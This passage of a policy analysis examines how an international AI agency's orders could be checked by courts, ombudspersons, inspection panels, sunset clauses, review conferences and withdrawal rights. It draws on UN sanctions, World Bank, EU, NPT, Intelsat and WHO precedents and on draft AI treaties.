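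Judges would also struggle to decide whether a model's behaviour was dangerous. EU courts usually leave complex technical assessments to the Commission, but they check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. An AI court could do the same, checking, for instance, whether the agency tested the right model and whether its tests contradicted each other. Its judges could also include technical experts, as those of Europe's Unified Patent Court do.

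Courts would be especially useful against selective enforcement, because a judge could privately compare the ISIA's files on similar runs, which the agency would keep from other states. EU courts also ask whether a measure is proportionate, a principle that *Proportionate Sanctions?* treats as a constitutional limit on the Council's discretion. If the agency stopped a whole class of runs, an AI court could ask whether pausing one would have been enough.

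The most serious objection is that judges would delay an order that might save lives. If a judge suspended a pause for two weeks to read the evidence, a large training run might finish in that time, and a later ruling for the agency could not undo it. Anyone who shares MIRI's view of superintelligence has good reason to deny courts this power, even if judges would rarely use it.

But the objection applies mainly when a court suspends an order during review. Review does not delay an order that stays in force in the meantime, as orders normally do in the EU, but the company then bears the cost. The hypothetical company with 10,000 idle chips would lose about $230 million during a General Court case of average length. A special panel required to rule within 14 days would reduce the loss to about $7 million, which the agency could pay from a compensation fund if it lost the case.

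Officials who expected a judge to examine every order might still hesitate, and a cautious official could wait too long for better evidence. Judges could limit this effect by asking whether the order was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, not whether the danger turned out to be real. They could also delay annulment, as the court did in the 2008 Kadi judgment, so that the agency could keep a badly justified order in force for a few days while it corrected the reasons.

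A fast court would need the right to rule on expired orders, or the agency could avoid judgment by issuing orders that expire before a ruling. The court would also need protection against blocked appointments, which emptied the WTO's Appellate Body.

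## Inspection panels and ombudspersons

Governments that would not let a court annul an AI agency's orders might still accept an outside reviewer who can only investigate and recommend. The reviewer may be an *ombudsperson*, an independent official who examines complaints, or an *inspection panel* of a few experts. Such reviews usually follow the same steps:

1. Somebody complains about a decision, and the reviewer checks whether the rules allow the complaint.
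2. The reviewer asks the institution for its files and hears both sides.
3. The reviewer writes a report with findings and usually a recommendation.
4. The institution replies, often by a deadline.
5. If the institution refuses to act, the reviewer can publish the disagreement or report it to a political body.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a power to warn, audit or recommend does not amount to control over AI unless somebody can also stop a harmful decision in time and must answer for failing to do so. However, treaty writers can give a recommendation force by letting it take effect unless the institution votes against it. The UN Security Council has done this for one of its sanctions lists.

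### The sanctions Ombudsperson

A committee of all 15 UN Security Council members keeps a list of people and groups linked to Islamic State and al-Qaida. Every UN member must freeze their assets, and listed people generally cannot travel abroad. The Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in 2009, under pressure from the first Kadi judgment, and gave the office's recommendations more force in 2011. The UN Secretary-General appoints the Ombudsperson.

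Only those on the list can petition. According to the United Nations' *For Future Petitioners*, they need no lawyer or special form and may write in any language. They can dispute the facts, argue that the facts do not link them to either group, or show that they have since broken their ties. Nobody can appeal the result, but a rejected petitioner can petition again with new information.

The case of Yassine Chekkouri, which ended in 2024, shows how long this takes. Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, gives the dates:

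| Date | Step | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2023 | Ombudsperson sends the petition to the committee | 0 |
| 23 December 2023 | Information-gathering ends | 183 |
| 23 April 2024 | Ombudsperson submits a report to the committee | 305 |
| 21 June 2024 | Ombudsperson presents the report | 364 |
| 23 August 2024 | Committee removes the name | 427 |
| 6 September 2024 | Petitioner receives the decision and an edited report | 441 |

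The Ombudsperson first asks governments for information and evidence, then questions the petitioner, often in person. After that, the Ombudsperson assesses in a report whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing, not whether the committee was right to list the person originally. A successful petitioner therefore comes off the list without any finding that the committee made a mistake.

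If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after a fixed period unless all 15 members want to keep it or the matter goes to the Security Council, according to the UN Security Council. The committee therefore cannot reject a removal recommendation if even one member supports it, but any member can ask for the case to go to the Council, where the permanent members have vetoes. By May 2024 the committee had never overturned a recommendation, according to the United Nations.

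By 26 September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases through this process, granting 71 requests and refusing 31. As a result, it had removed 66 individuals and 28 organisations or companies. It has removed more names since, including one in June 2025, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*.

Petitioners have become less successful. By February 2019, 57 of 74 (77 per cent) had won (United Nations, 2019), but over the next five and a half years only 14 of 28 did. The office has not necessarily become stricter, since the people with the strongest cases may have applied first. Few people now apply. The office received no new petitions in the six months before Malanjum's report, and he thought that many listed people did not know it existed.

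Critics question how independent the Ombudsperson can be. A United Nations budget document describes the office as a separate mission with budgetary independence, but the UN Secretariat still administers it. Malanjum wrote that the Secretariat's measures "do not truly resolve the underlying structural problems". He had no deputy, and he worried about who would protect his staff if the post fell vacant, as it did for almost a year from August 2017. The UN's cash shortage also made it harder to plan trips to interview petitioners, and he considered these interviews essential for judging their credibility.

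The Security Council also decides whether the Ombudsperson's office continues. In June 2024 it voted 14 to 0, with Russia abstaining, to extend the mandate for 36 months (United Nations, 2024), and it promised to review the mandate by 17 May 2027. The members whose decisions the Ombudsperson reviews could therefore end the reviews by not renewing the mandate.

The Ombudsperson cannot force governments to hand over secret evidence. By September 2024 the office had agreements or arrangements with 22 states for sharing classified information, and with one more on an ad hoc basis. In the two cases that ended in the previous six months, seven states had not replied to its requests. Withheld evidence may help petitioners, because a government that wants to keep somebody on the sanctions list has to support its claim. But petitioners cannot fully answer secret evidence, and they receive the Ombudsperson's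 report, in edited form, only after the sanctions committee has decided.

Malanjum suggested publishing edited reports when petitioners succeed. He accepted that governments might then share less information, which could weaken the evidence behind the reasoning. People on the UN's other sanctions lists have no access to the Ombudsperson and apply instead to an official called the Focal Point, whose mandate the Council strengthened in 2024 (United Nations, 2024).

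### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank lends governments money for projects such as roads and dams. Its three-member Inspection Panel has examined complaints about these projects since 1994. Two or more people in the project's country can complain if they believe that the bank broke its own policies and that this has harmed them or probably will. They must first raise the problem with the bank's staff.

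Once the World Bank Inspection Panel registers a complaint, the bank's managers reply and the Panel checks whether the complaint is eligible. The Panel then recommends whether to investigate, but the bank's board decides. According to the Panel, in April 2026 the board accepted its advice to investigate a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique and not to investigate a forest project in Indonesia. Investigators judge the bank's conduct, not the borrowing government's, and can read the bank's files, question its staff and visit the site.

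The World Bank Inspection Panel handles few cases. By May 2026, it had received 186 complaints from 56 countries, an average of about six a year, according to ovr.news' *World Bank Considers Complaint System Changes* (2026). In the financial year that ended in June 2025, it received eight new requests and registered six, according to the Panel's *News & Visuals*.

Some complaints have changed projects. In 2023, villagers and herders near Tanzania's Ruaha National Park complained about REGROW, a tourism and conservation project they blamed for evictions and violence by park rangers. The bank stopped payments in April 2024, and the project ended that November at the government's request. The Panel also found serious failures in the bank's supervision. Campaigners had put pressure on the bank too, so the Panel probably does not deserve all the credit.

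A borrower can also escape the process by giving up the loan. In 2000 the Inspection Panel criticised the World Bank's preparation of a plan to resettle about 58,000 poor farmers in Qinghai, a Chinese province with a large Tibetan population. When members of the board wanted further conditions, China withdrew its request and said it would pay for the work itself. The bank avoided a badly prepared project, but the people the project might have harmed lost the protection of the bank's rules.

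The evidence that complainants get a remedy is much weaker than the evidence that complaints change projects. The Panel cannot award compensation. After an adverse finding, managers write an action plan and the board approves it. In Tanzania, campaigners who had supported the villagers objected that the plan did not compensate the villagers directly. Managers have reported on action plans twice a year since 2016, and the Panel publishes their reports, as in the World Bank Inspection Panel's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025). Managers are reporting on their own work, but since 2020 the board has been able to let the Panel check their claims in some cases.

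The World Bank Group has three bodies for complaints and is considering how to combine them. *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (Global Issues, 2026) describes proposals that include a permanent chair with a six-year term and authority to decide which cases need the Inspection Panel's attention. This would weaken the board's control over whether an investigation begins. The article also argues that three members can resist pressure from management better than one can, which is a good argument against making one ombudsperson solely responsible for reviewing an AI agency.

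### The European Ombudsman

The European Ombudsman has the widest remit of the three. Any EU citizen or resident can complain about *maladministration*, which means that an EU institution has acted unlawfully, unfairly or carelessly. The complainant need not have suffered personally, and the Ombudsman can also open an inquiry without a complaint.

EU institutions must give the Ombudsman the information requested, including classified documents, subject to security rules. If the Ombudsman finds maladministration and cannot arrange a solution, it issues a recommendation, and the institution has three months to reply. If the institution rejects the recommendation, the Ombudsman can close the case with public criticism or send a special report to the European Parliament. Parliament can add political pressure but cannot force the institution to comply.

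The European Ombudsman receives more than 2,000 complaints in a typical year but opens only a few hundred inquiries, largely because many complaints concern national governments, which it cannot investigate. By its own count, EU institutions have accepted roughly four fifths of its proposals in recent years. That figure may overstate their compliance, since an answer to a neglected letter can count as much as a change in policy.

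In 2024 the European Ombudsman at the time, Emily O'Reilly, asked the European Commission how it decided when to use AI in its own decision-making. In November 2025 her successor, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several urgent legislative proposals, including one on companies' environmental reporting. The same month, the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, also without a full impact assessment. Anjinho's finding did not cover that proposal, but critics could apply the same reasoning to it. An international AI agency would often claim urgency too, and a reviewer could ask whether the claim justified skipping procedural steps.

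The European Ombudsman's staff mainly examine procedure. The Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* sets out a plan to strengthen the office's capacity in AI during 2026, but judging whether a training run was dangerous would require a different kind of expertise.

### How the reviewers compare

| Measure | Sanctions Ombudsperson | World Bank Inspection Panel | European Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a case | People and organisations on the list | Two or more people affected by a project | Any EU citizen or resident, or the Ombudsman |
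| Access to confidential material | What governments choose to share | The bank's files and staff | Files from EU institutions, under security rules |
| Effect of a finding | Removal, unless all 15 members object or the Council takes the case | An action plan that the bank's board must approve | A reply from the institution, then possibly a report to Parliament |
| Protection from dismissal or cuts | Weak, with a mandate that expires in June 2027 | Single five-year terms, but the board sets the budget | Only the EU's top court can dismiss the Ombudsman, but Parliament and governments set the budget |

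The Ombudsperson's 70 per cent success rate is the share of petitioners who won, whereas the European Ombudsman's 80 per cent compliance rate is the share of proposals that institutions accepted. Up to May 2024, the sanctions committee had accepted all of the Ombudsperson's recommendations. The default rule probably explains part of this, but an Ombudsperson might also avoid recommendations that committee members would resist.

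The European Ombudsman is better protected because the institutions it reviews do not control the appointment. Parliament elects the Ombudsman and examines the office's work each year, as in the European Parliament's *Report on the annual report on the activities of the European Ombudsman* (2026). Speakers at a United Nations (2026) discussion of ombudsman offices called for protected budgets and transparent appointments. An international AI agency would have no parliament above it, so its treaty would have to provide these protections.

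### A reviewer for an AI agency

The governance articles in both MIRI drafts create political and technical organs but no ombudsperson or inspection panel. Scher and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers to reveal hidden chips and banned research, but an inspector who saw the agency favour one country would have no independent office to report it to.

Laboratories should be able to complain about orders that affect them, and so should individual scientists, because the agency's research rules could end a person's career. The treaty could also follow the European Ombudsman in accepting complaints from members of the public, who could then object that the agency had wrongly approved a dangerous run. The EU's courts usually refuse such cases, so a reviewer may be the only outsider able to hear them. Complaints from people not directly affected could follow a slower timetable to avoid delaying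 urgent cases.

The reviewer would need technical staff with security clearance who could read training code and repeat the agency's tests. When governments join, they should agree on clearances and rules for sharing secrets, as Malanjum recommended for sanctions cases. The agency should have to open all its files to the reviewer, who should disregard any evidence that a government refused to show. The World Bank bars Panel members from later working for it, and an AI treaty could similarly bar reviewers for several years from jobs at the agency or at companies involved in their cases.

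Deadlines would have to be in days. At the earlier hypothetical cost of $480,000 a day for 10,000 idle chips, a review as long as Chekkouri's would cost a company about $205 million. A shorter timetable might work as follows:

- **Day 1:** The reviewer accepts the complaint, and the agency opens its files.
- **Day 3:** Governments provide any further evidence.
- **Day 6:** The laboratory answers the evidence, or a summary if some of it is secret.
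- **Day 9:** The reviewer sends a report to the company and the board.
- **Day 12:** If the reviewer found no reasonable and credible basis for the order, it ends unless the board votes to keep it.

The idle chips would then cost about $6 million. This pace is more realistic than it looks, because the agency would already have most of the evidence, whereas the sanctions Ombudsperson has to ask many governments for it.

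A fast reviewer could make mistakes, so the number of votes needed to reject a recommendation matters. Suppose a reviewer mistakenly recommends ending a justified pause, and each of the ISIA's 15 board members independently has a 90 per cent chance of wanting to keep it. All 15 would agree only 21 per cent of the time, so the sanctions committee's rule, which requires a unanimous vote to reject a recommendation, would usually let the pause end. If eight votes were enough, the board would almost always keep the pause. The unanimous rule suits cases where the agency can easily correct a mistake, such as the removal of a scientist from a list of people barred from certain work.

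The coalition draft's council has two members, so the unanimous rule would let the laboratory's home government end a pause as soon as the reviewer recommended doing so. But that government can already veto the order under the draft, so the rule would protect companies in other countries more than American or Chinese ones.

Three reviewers with single, staggered terms would be harder to pressure than one, and the others could continue working if one resigned. A treaty could set their budget as a share of the agency's and let an independent tribunal decide whether to dismiss them. Reviewers should remain in office until their successors arrive, so that blocked appointments like those at the WTO don't leave posts empty.

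## Expiry dates, renewal votes and review conferences

A reviewer examines one decision at a time and may never ask whether the agency should still exist. A sunset clause in a treaty makes states consider that question, because it ends a power or a body on a set date unless they renew it. A review conference is milder. It is a regular meeting where all the members discuss how the treaty is working but usually cannot end it.

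The effect of a sunset clause depends mostly on what happens if governments cannot agree. A state that can block the members' decision can close a body that expires unless they renew it, or keep open a body that continues until they vote to end it.

### North Korea: two rules side by side

The Security Council used both rules for North Korea. Its sanctions have no end date, so lifting them takes a new resolution, which the United States could veto. But the panel of experts that reported on violations needed a new mandate every year, which Russia or China could veto. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* reports that the Council created the eight-member panel in 2009 and renewed it unanimously for 14 years.

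Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes Russia's proposal in early 2024 that the sanctions should also end each year unless the Council renewed them. Russia could then have ended the sanctions by vetoing their renewal. Most members refused, but the United States, which drafted the renewal, made smaller concessions. Under its draft, the panel's midterm report would become confidential, and the sanctions committee would report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90. Annual renewal can therefore weaken an inspectorate even if it survives, because members can demand changes each time.

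On 28 March, 13 members voted for the renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The panel closed a month later. The American delegate said that the panel had begun to report on Russia's breaches of the sanctions. Russia's delegate said that the panel printed biased information, and that open-ended sanctions had failed while burdening ordinary North Koreans. The complaint about open-ended sanctions has some merit, since any one permanent member can keep them in place forever. But Russia's veto left the sanctions in place and removed only the UN experts who reported on who was breaking them.

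In October 2024, 11 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The team published its second report a year later. Unlike the UN panel, it has no Russian or Chinese members, and North Korea calls it "recklessly formed" outside the UN system, according to The Standard's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity KCNA says*. If an AI inspectorate lapsed, a similar group could still collect intelligence but would have no right to enter a data centre in a country that had not joined.

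### The end of the Syria investigation

The Security Council's joint investigation with the OPCW into chemical attacks in Syria also ended because the Council could not renew it. Russia vetoed a renewal on 24 October 2017, shortly before the team reported on an attack in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Sanders-Zakre notes in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* that Russia left open the possibility of changing its position after seeing the results. The team blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for the Khan Shaykhun attack and Islamic State for another attack.

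On 16 November, Russia vetoed an American draft that had 11 votes. Russia's version, which would have changed how the team worked, received four of the nine votes it needed. The next day Japan proposed a 30-day extension to allow more talks. Twelve members supported it but Russia vetoed that too, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017), and the mandate expired at midnight.

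Russia argued that the investigation had fundamental flaws, and some of its criticisms, such as the lack of visits to attack sites, were reasonable. But the expiry date let Russia end the investigation without persuading anyone that it was flawed. Investigators also have a reason to soften a report if they know their mandate ends a few weeks after it. An AI treaty could reduce this pressure by letting an investigation continue until its case is closed, whatever happens to the rest of the mandate.

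### Vetoes that keep something alive

The Council has sometimes chosen the opposite rule. In 1999 it created a UN administration in Kosovo for an initial 12 months, after which it would continue unless the Council decided otherwise. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and the United States and many other countries recognised it. Russia did not, and it can veto any resolution that would close the mission. The mission was still there 25 years after it began, although it no longer did most of its original work.

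The 2015 resolution on Iran applied the same idea to penalties, through the 30-day rule described earlier. After Britain, France and Germany invoked it on 28 August 2025, the Council voted on 19 September on a draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Four members voted for it, nine voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision for six months failed by the same count a week later. Both drafts fell five votes short, so no permanent member had to use the reversed veto to bring the sanctions back.

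The dispute was over which states could start the process for restoring sanctions. The United States had tried in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear agreement, and 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected its claim that it was still a participant. In 2025 Russia and China argued that the three European governments had broken the agreement themselves and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. They also consider that the resolution ended on 18 October 2025, its original expiry date, and that the sanctions ended with it. A reversed veto can stop one state from blocking a decision, but that state can still reject the result, and governments now disagree about whether the sanctions are in force. An AI treaty with a similar rule would need a court or another body to decide whether a complaint was valid.

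### From 25 years to no end date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably the closest precedent for an AI treaty with an expiry date. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but Italy, West Germany and others were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons permanently before they knew how the treaty would work. The compromise was to hold a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1970, where a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

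The political scientist Barbara Koremenos finds that limits on duration are common in a random sample of treaties registered with the UN. She explains them as a response to uncertainty. Governments that cannot predict who will gain from an agreement accept it for a limited time, learn how it works and then renegotiate. This argument applies well to AI, since few areas of policy are more uncertain.

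In May 1995 the members made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent without a formal vote, because its supporters had already shown that they had a majority. States without nuclear weapons received promises in return, including a test-ban treaty by 1996, stronger review conferences and work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Governments concluded the test-ban treaty, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone still doesn't exist. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document. The states without nuclear weapons had the most influence just before the decision, and they gave most of it up by agreeing to a permanent treaty. But this also removed the risk that the treaty would collapse at the next deadline.

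### Intelsat's interim agreements

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought uses as its model for a joint AI project, began under agreements that its founders meant to replace. The United States wanted to start quickly, and it accepted a later renegotiation in exchange for favourable early terms. Forethought's history gives the sequence:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 1964 | Members sign interim agreements, and the United States has 60.1% of the votes |
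| December 1968 | Intelsat's governing committee reports on the alternatives, as the agreements required |
| February 1969 | Negotiations on permanent agreements begin in a conference of members and observers |
| May 1971 | The conference agrees a text, based on a compromise from Japan and Australia |
| February 1973 | The permanent agreements take effect, with the American vote capped at 40% |

COMSAT also lost the management of the system. The interim agreements remained in force until the permanent ones replaced them, so a deadlock would not have shut down the satellites. However, this also meant the United States could gain by delaying, and its negotiators had tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

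Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends an interim agreement because the first project to build AGI might become so powerful that it effectively governed the world. Designing a good world government in advance is very hard, and people might do it better later, with more time and help from AGI. An interim agreement also lets a small group of founders start before settling every dispute.

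The comparison is weakest on bargaining power. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could expect better terms if they waited. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance in AI is likely to grow. Forethought's draft treaty makes this worse by letting the permanent arrangements wait until five years after AGI is developed. If the project had overwhelming power by then, the other founders would be asking its strongest member to give up some of that power, with little to offer in return. The draft also does not specify who would vote on the permanent arrangements or what would happen if the talks failed. Starting the renegotiation before AGI, perhaps when models reached an agreed level of ability, would better protect the smaller founders.

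### How temporary bodies last

EU experience suggests that renewals can become a habit. The EU created its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in 2004 for five years, extended its life three times and made it permanent in 2019. This is weak evidence of abuse, because cyberattacks had become a bigger problem in the meantime. The EU did let other temporary arrangements end. It closed its agency for rebuilding the Balkans in 2008, when its mandate ran out, and let its Covid travel certificates expire in June 2023 after one extension. The treaty behind the European Coal and Steel Community expired in 2002 after 50 years, although the EU's other institutions took over its work. These cases are too few to show how often temporary arrangements are renewed, but in each one the outcome followed the need for the work more closely than the legal expiry date.

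The EU's AI Act uses a milder rule. For five years from August 2024, the Commission may change certain details of the law, including the amount of computation above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. This power renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. No single government can end the power or prevent it from ending. The Commission must report on how it has used the power.

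Without an expiry date, an organisation can survive long after it has stopped being useful. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), by the political scientist Julia Gray, examined international economic organisations and found that about 52 per cent were working, about 10 per cent were effectively dead, and the other 38 per cent were "zombies", which continued to operate but made little progress towards their goals. Gray attributes much of the difference to whether an organisation has independent, capable staff. Her sample does not include arms inspectors, but a zombie AI inspectorate would be more dangerous than a zombie trade body, because governments might stop watching for secret training runs, believing the agency was doing so.

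### Reviews in the AI drafts

The coalition draft by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration. It calls for a review conference three years after it takes effect and every three years after that, with every member invited. But the Executive Council convenes the conference, and the draft gives the conference no power beyond assessing the agreement. Members can propose amendments to the council, which need not adopt them and can amend the agreement on its own.

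The commentary cites the review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a way to adapt a treaty that is hard to amend. Those conferences decide by consensus among all members, so a small state can block a decision, which it could not do at the coalition's conference. The interval is also long. At the rate of progress that the paper cites, three years of better methods would cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 27. The paper acknowledges that the interval may need to be shorter.

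The yearly conferences in Miotti's compute-cap treaty better match the speed of AI development. But the text leaves the future agency to adjust the thresholds, and it has no clause on duration, so the ban would continue by default.

### The fear of restarting a race

Scher and colleagues worry that if one country left the agreement and raced towards superintelligence, others would follow. An expiry date could release every country at once. Their draft requires a state that withdraws to give up its large chip clusters first, but if the agreement expired, every state would keep its clusters. The race might even begin before the expiry date. A government that doubted renewal would prepare by hiring researchers and planning data centres, and rivals that saw this would do the same, making renewal less likely.

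The severity of this danger depends on the voting rule. Suppose governments vote independently every five years, and each has a 90 per cent chance of wanting to keep a well-run agency and a 30 per cent chance of wanting to keep a discredited one.

| Rule | Well-run agency survives five votes | Discredited agency survives one vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ends unless both members of a two-state council renew it | 35% | 9% |
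| Continues unless both members of a two-state council end it | 95% | 51% |
| Ends unless eight members of a 15-state board renew it | Over 99.9% | 5% |

Under the coalition draft's two-member council, a renewal vote would probably end a good agency within 25 years, while a termination vote would often preserve a bad one. A majority vote on a larger board does much better on both counts. The advantage shrinks if members vote in three blocs of five, since a well-run agency would then survive five votes 87 per cent of the time and a discredited one would survive a single vote 22 per cent of the time. The result also assumes that a great power would accept losing the vote. If it left the treaty instead, the race could restart.

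The case for permanent limits on training is strongest for people who share MIRI's view of the danger, because they think a single failed renewal could lead to human extinction. But permanent limits do not require a permanent council. The treaty could keep the thresholds and inspections in force until states replaced them, and set an end date for the parts most open to abuse, such as the council's membership, its voting rules and its power to widen the list of banned research. Inspections would have to be permanent, unlike the Security Council's monitoring of North Korea, which was temporary even though the restrictions were permanent.

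Drafters would also need a fallback in case the talks on a new council failed. If the old council stayed in place, its two members could refuse to negotiate and lose nothing. The treaty could instead transfer the council's powers after ten years to a larger elected board, such as the ISIA's, unless the members agreed on something else. The United States and China would then have a reason to offer other states acceptable terms before the deadline. They might refuse to sign such a treaty, although the United States signed the Intelsat agreements knowing it would probably have less control later.

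## Withdrawal rights

A right to withdraw lets one government leave a treaty while it continues for the others, unlike an expiry date. The right can restrain an agency even if nobody uses it. If a member leaves, the agency loses that country's funding, access to its data centres and some of its own claim to act for the whole world, so the other members have a reason to treat each country fairly enough that it will want to stay.

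### How a threat to leave works

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans use a simple model in *Insuring the weak* to explain why governments that expect to lose votes ask for exit clauses. In the model, a weak member gains *θ* by joining an organisation. The stronger members then pass a policy that moves an amount *x* from the weak member to themselves, leaving it with *θ* − *x*. If the weak member can leave freely, it will do so once *x* is greater than *θ*, so stronger members who want it to stay must keep *x* at or below *θ*. Everyone can foresee the exit, so nobody has to threaten it, and an exit clause may have an effect even if no government has used it.

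A member that leaves an organisation loses something, such as trade or reputation, and the more it would lose, the more the other members can take from it before it leaves. If a weak member gains *θ* from the organisation and would lose *c* by leaving, it will stay until the amount the others take, *x*, is greater than *θ* + *c*. For example, a member that gains 10 will tolerate losing up to 10 if it can leave freely, but up to 40 if it would lose 30 by leaving.

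For a threat to withdraw to work, the member must have something the others would miss, and leaving must be tolerable enough for the member that the others believe the threat. The notice period must be long enough for bargaining, but if it is very long, the organisation can wait for the member's next government. The other members must also be able to offer a concession that they would rather make than lose the member.

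These conditions favour states that already have influence. An AI agency would struggle without the United States but would be little affected if Uruguay left. A threat to leave therefore protects a great power facing a hostile majority better than it protects a small state facing a great power.

Even so, small states want the right to withdraw. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports exit clauses in 41 per cent of organisations that decide by unanimity, 57 per cent of those with equal votes and majority rule, and 77 per cent of those with weighted votes. When governments were creating the IMF, an adviser to the US State Department argued that the possibility of withdrawal "acts as a brake" on its larger members. The pattern across voting rules shows that governments see exit clauses as insurance, but not whether the clauses protect them in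 practice.

Forethought's draft treaty for a joint AI project is an exception, because it weights votes but has no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member can leave such a treaty if all the others consent. Otherwise it must show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. A founder that the United States kept outvoting would have weak legal grounds for leaving.

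### What exit clauses require

| Treaty or organisation | Notice | Reasons | Duties on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | Yes, to all members and the Security Council | None specified |
| EU | Two years, unless a deal takes effect sooner or all members agree to more time | No | Negotiate terms, although the state can leave without a deal |
| WTO | Six months | No | None specified |
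| IAEA | No waiting period | No | Pay that year's budget share and keep to inspection agreements |
| WHO | No exit clause | No rule | No rule |
| Miotti's compute-cap treaty | Six months | Yes, to the UN Secretary-General | None specified |
| Coalition draft | 12 months | No statement required | Give up large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not the six months given in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026). A state may withdraw only if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give its reasons, but because it judges for itself whether the condition is met, that duty mainly gives the Security Council time to respond.

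Leaving the IAEA ends a state's role in running the agency but not its duty to accept inspections. A non-nuclear state's main inspection agreement normally lasts as long as the state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea left the agency in June 1994, but its agreement stayed in force.

A member can also apply pressure without formally leaving. In September 1982, the United States stopped taking part in the IAEA after the General Conference rejected Israel's credentials. It returned early the next year, after the Director-General confirmed that Israel was still a full member. The United States was well placed to succeed because it could withhold a great deal and was asking for little.

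A determined government can leave an organisation even if its treaty has no withdrawal clause. The WHO's constitution has none, yet the Soviet Union and several allies stopped taking part around 1949 and 1950. The WHO classed them as inactive, and most returned later in the decade. The United States had joined in 1948 on the condition that it could leave after a year's notice if it paid its dues for that year.

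### North Korea: a threat that delayed inspections

In 1993, North Korea threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty during a dispute over its two suspected waste sites. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal the day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In a 1994 agreement, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. It did not have to satisfy the inspectors fully until much of the reactor project was complete. The threat left the agency's rules unchanged but delayed their application to a state the agency suspected of breaking them.

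The agreement collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty at once, arguing that only one day of its original notice remained. Finke notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate and that many states still consider North Korea bound. Treating it as bound did not get inspectors back into the country or prevent the 2006 nuclear test.

Governments responded by trying to make exit less useful. In 2009, the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. It also encouraged suppliers of nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back from any buyer that withdrew. These measures addressed the worst outcome, in which a state obtains technology as a member and uses it for weapons after leaving. But suppliers can recover equipment only if someone can force the former member to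 return it.

### Britain's departure from the EU

Britain's threat to leave the EU won concessions that never took effect. In February 2016, the other EU governments agreed to let it limit some benefits for newly arrived EU workers and to exempt it from the aim of "ever closer union". The agreement depended on Britain voting to stay, and it lapsed when voters chose to leave that June. A government can win better terms by credibly threatening to leave and then find that its public prefers to leave anyway.

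In March 2017, Britain gave notice under Article 50 that it would leave the EU. The two-year limit strengthened the EU's bargaining position, because Britain would have left without a deal if time ran out, and an extension required a unanimous vote of the other members. They extended the limit three times, and Britain left in January 2020. The EU's top court had ruled in December 2018 that Britain could cancel its notice without anyone's permission. That right made it easier for a government to use the notice period for bargaining.

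After Britain left, the EU defended itself but did not undertake major reform or become more like the organisation Britain had wanted. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, cite research showing that public support for integration rose in the remaining countries. A departure that harms the leaving state can also discourage others from following, which protects an organisation whether or not its critics were right.

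### The American withdrawals

The United States has left international organizations, or threatened to, more often than most countries, with varied results. Its clearest success was at the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. In October 2018, the Trump administration gave a year's notice of withdrawal, complaining that the rules made it too cheap to send small parcels from China. In September 2019, members agreed to let the United States set its own rates from the following year, and it withdrew the notice weeks before it would have taken effect. It helped that the demand was specific, the deadline was close and the other members needed American deliveries.

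In 2020 President Donald Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO, accusing it of mishandling Covid-19 and deferring to China, but Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal on taking office. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, adding that the United States paid too much, and the exit took effect in January 2026. The withdrawal led the WHO to cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, and its other members agreed to pay higher dues. It did not produce the reforms that Washington had demanded.

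In May 2025, the remaining members of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) suggests that this might have been impossible had the United States taken part. If so, the US departure let the majority go further in a direction the United States disliked. Similarly, if the most cautious member left an AI agency, the agency could lose the main opponent of a wider mandate.

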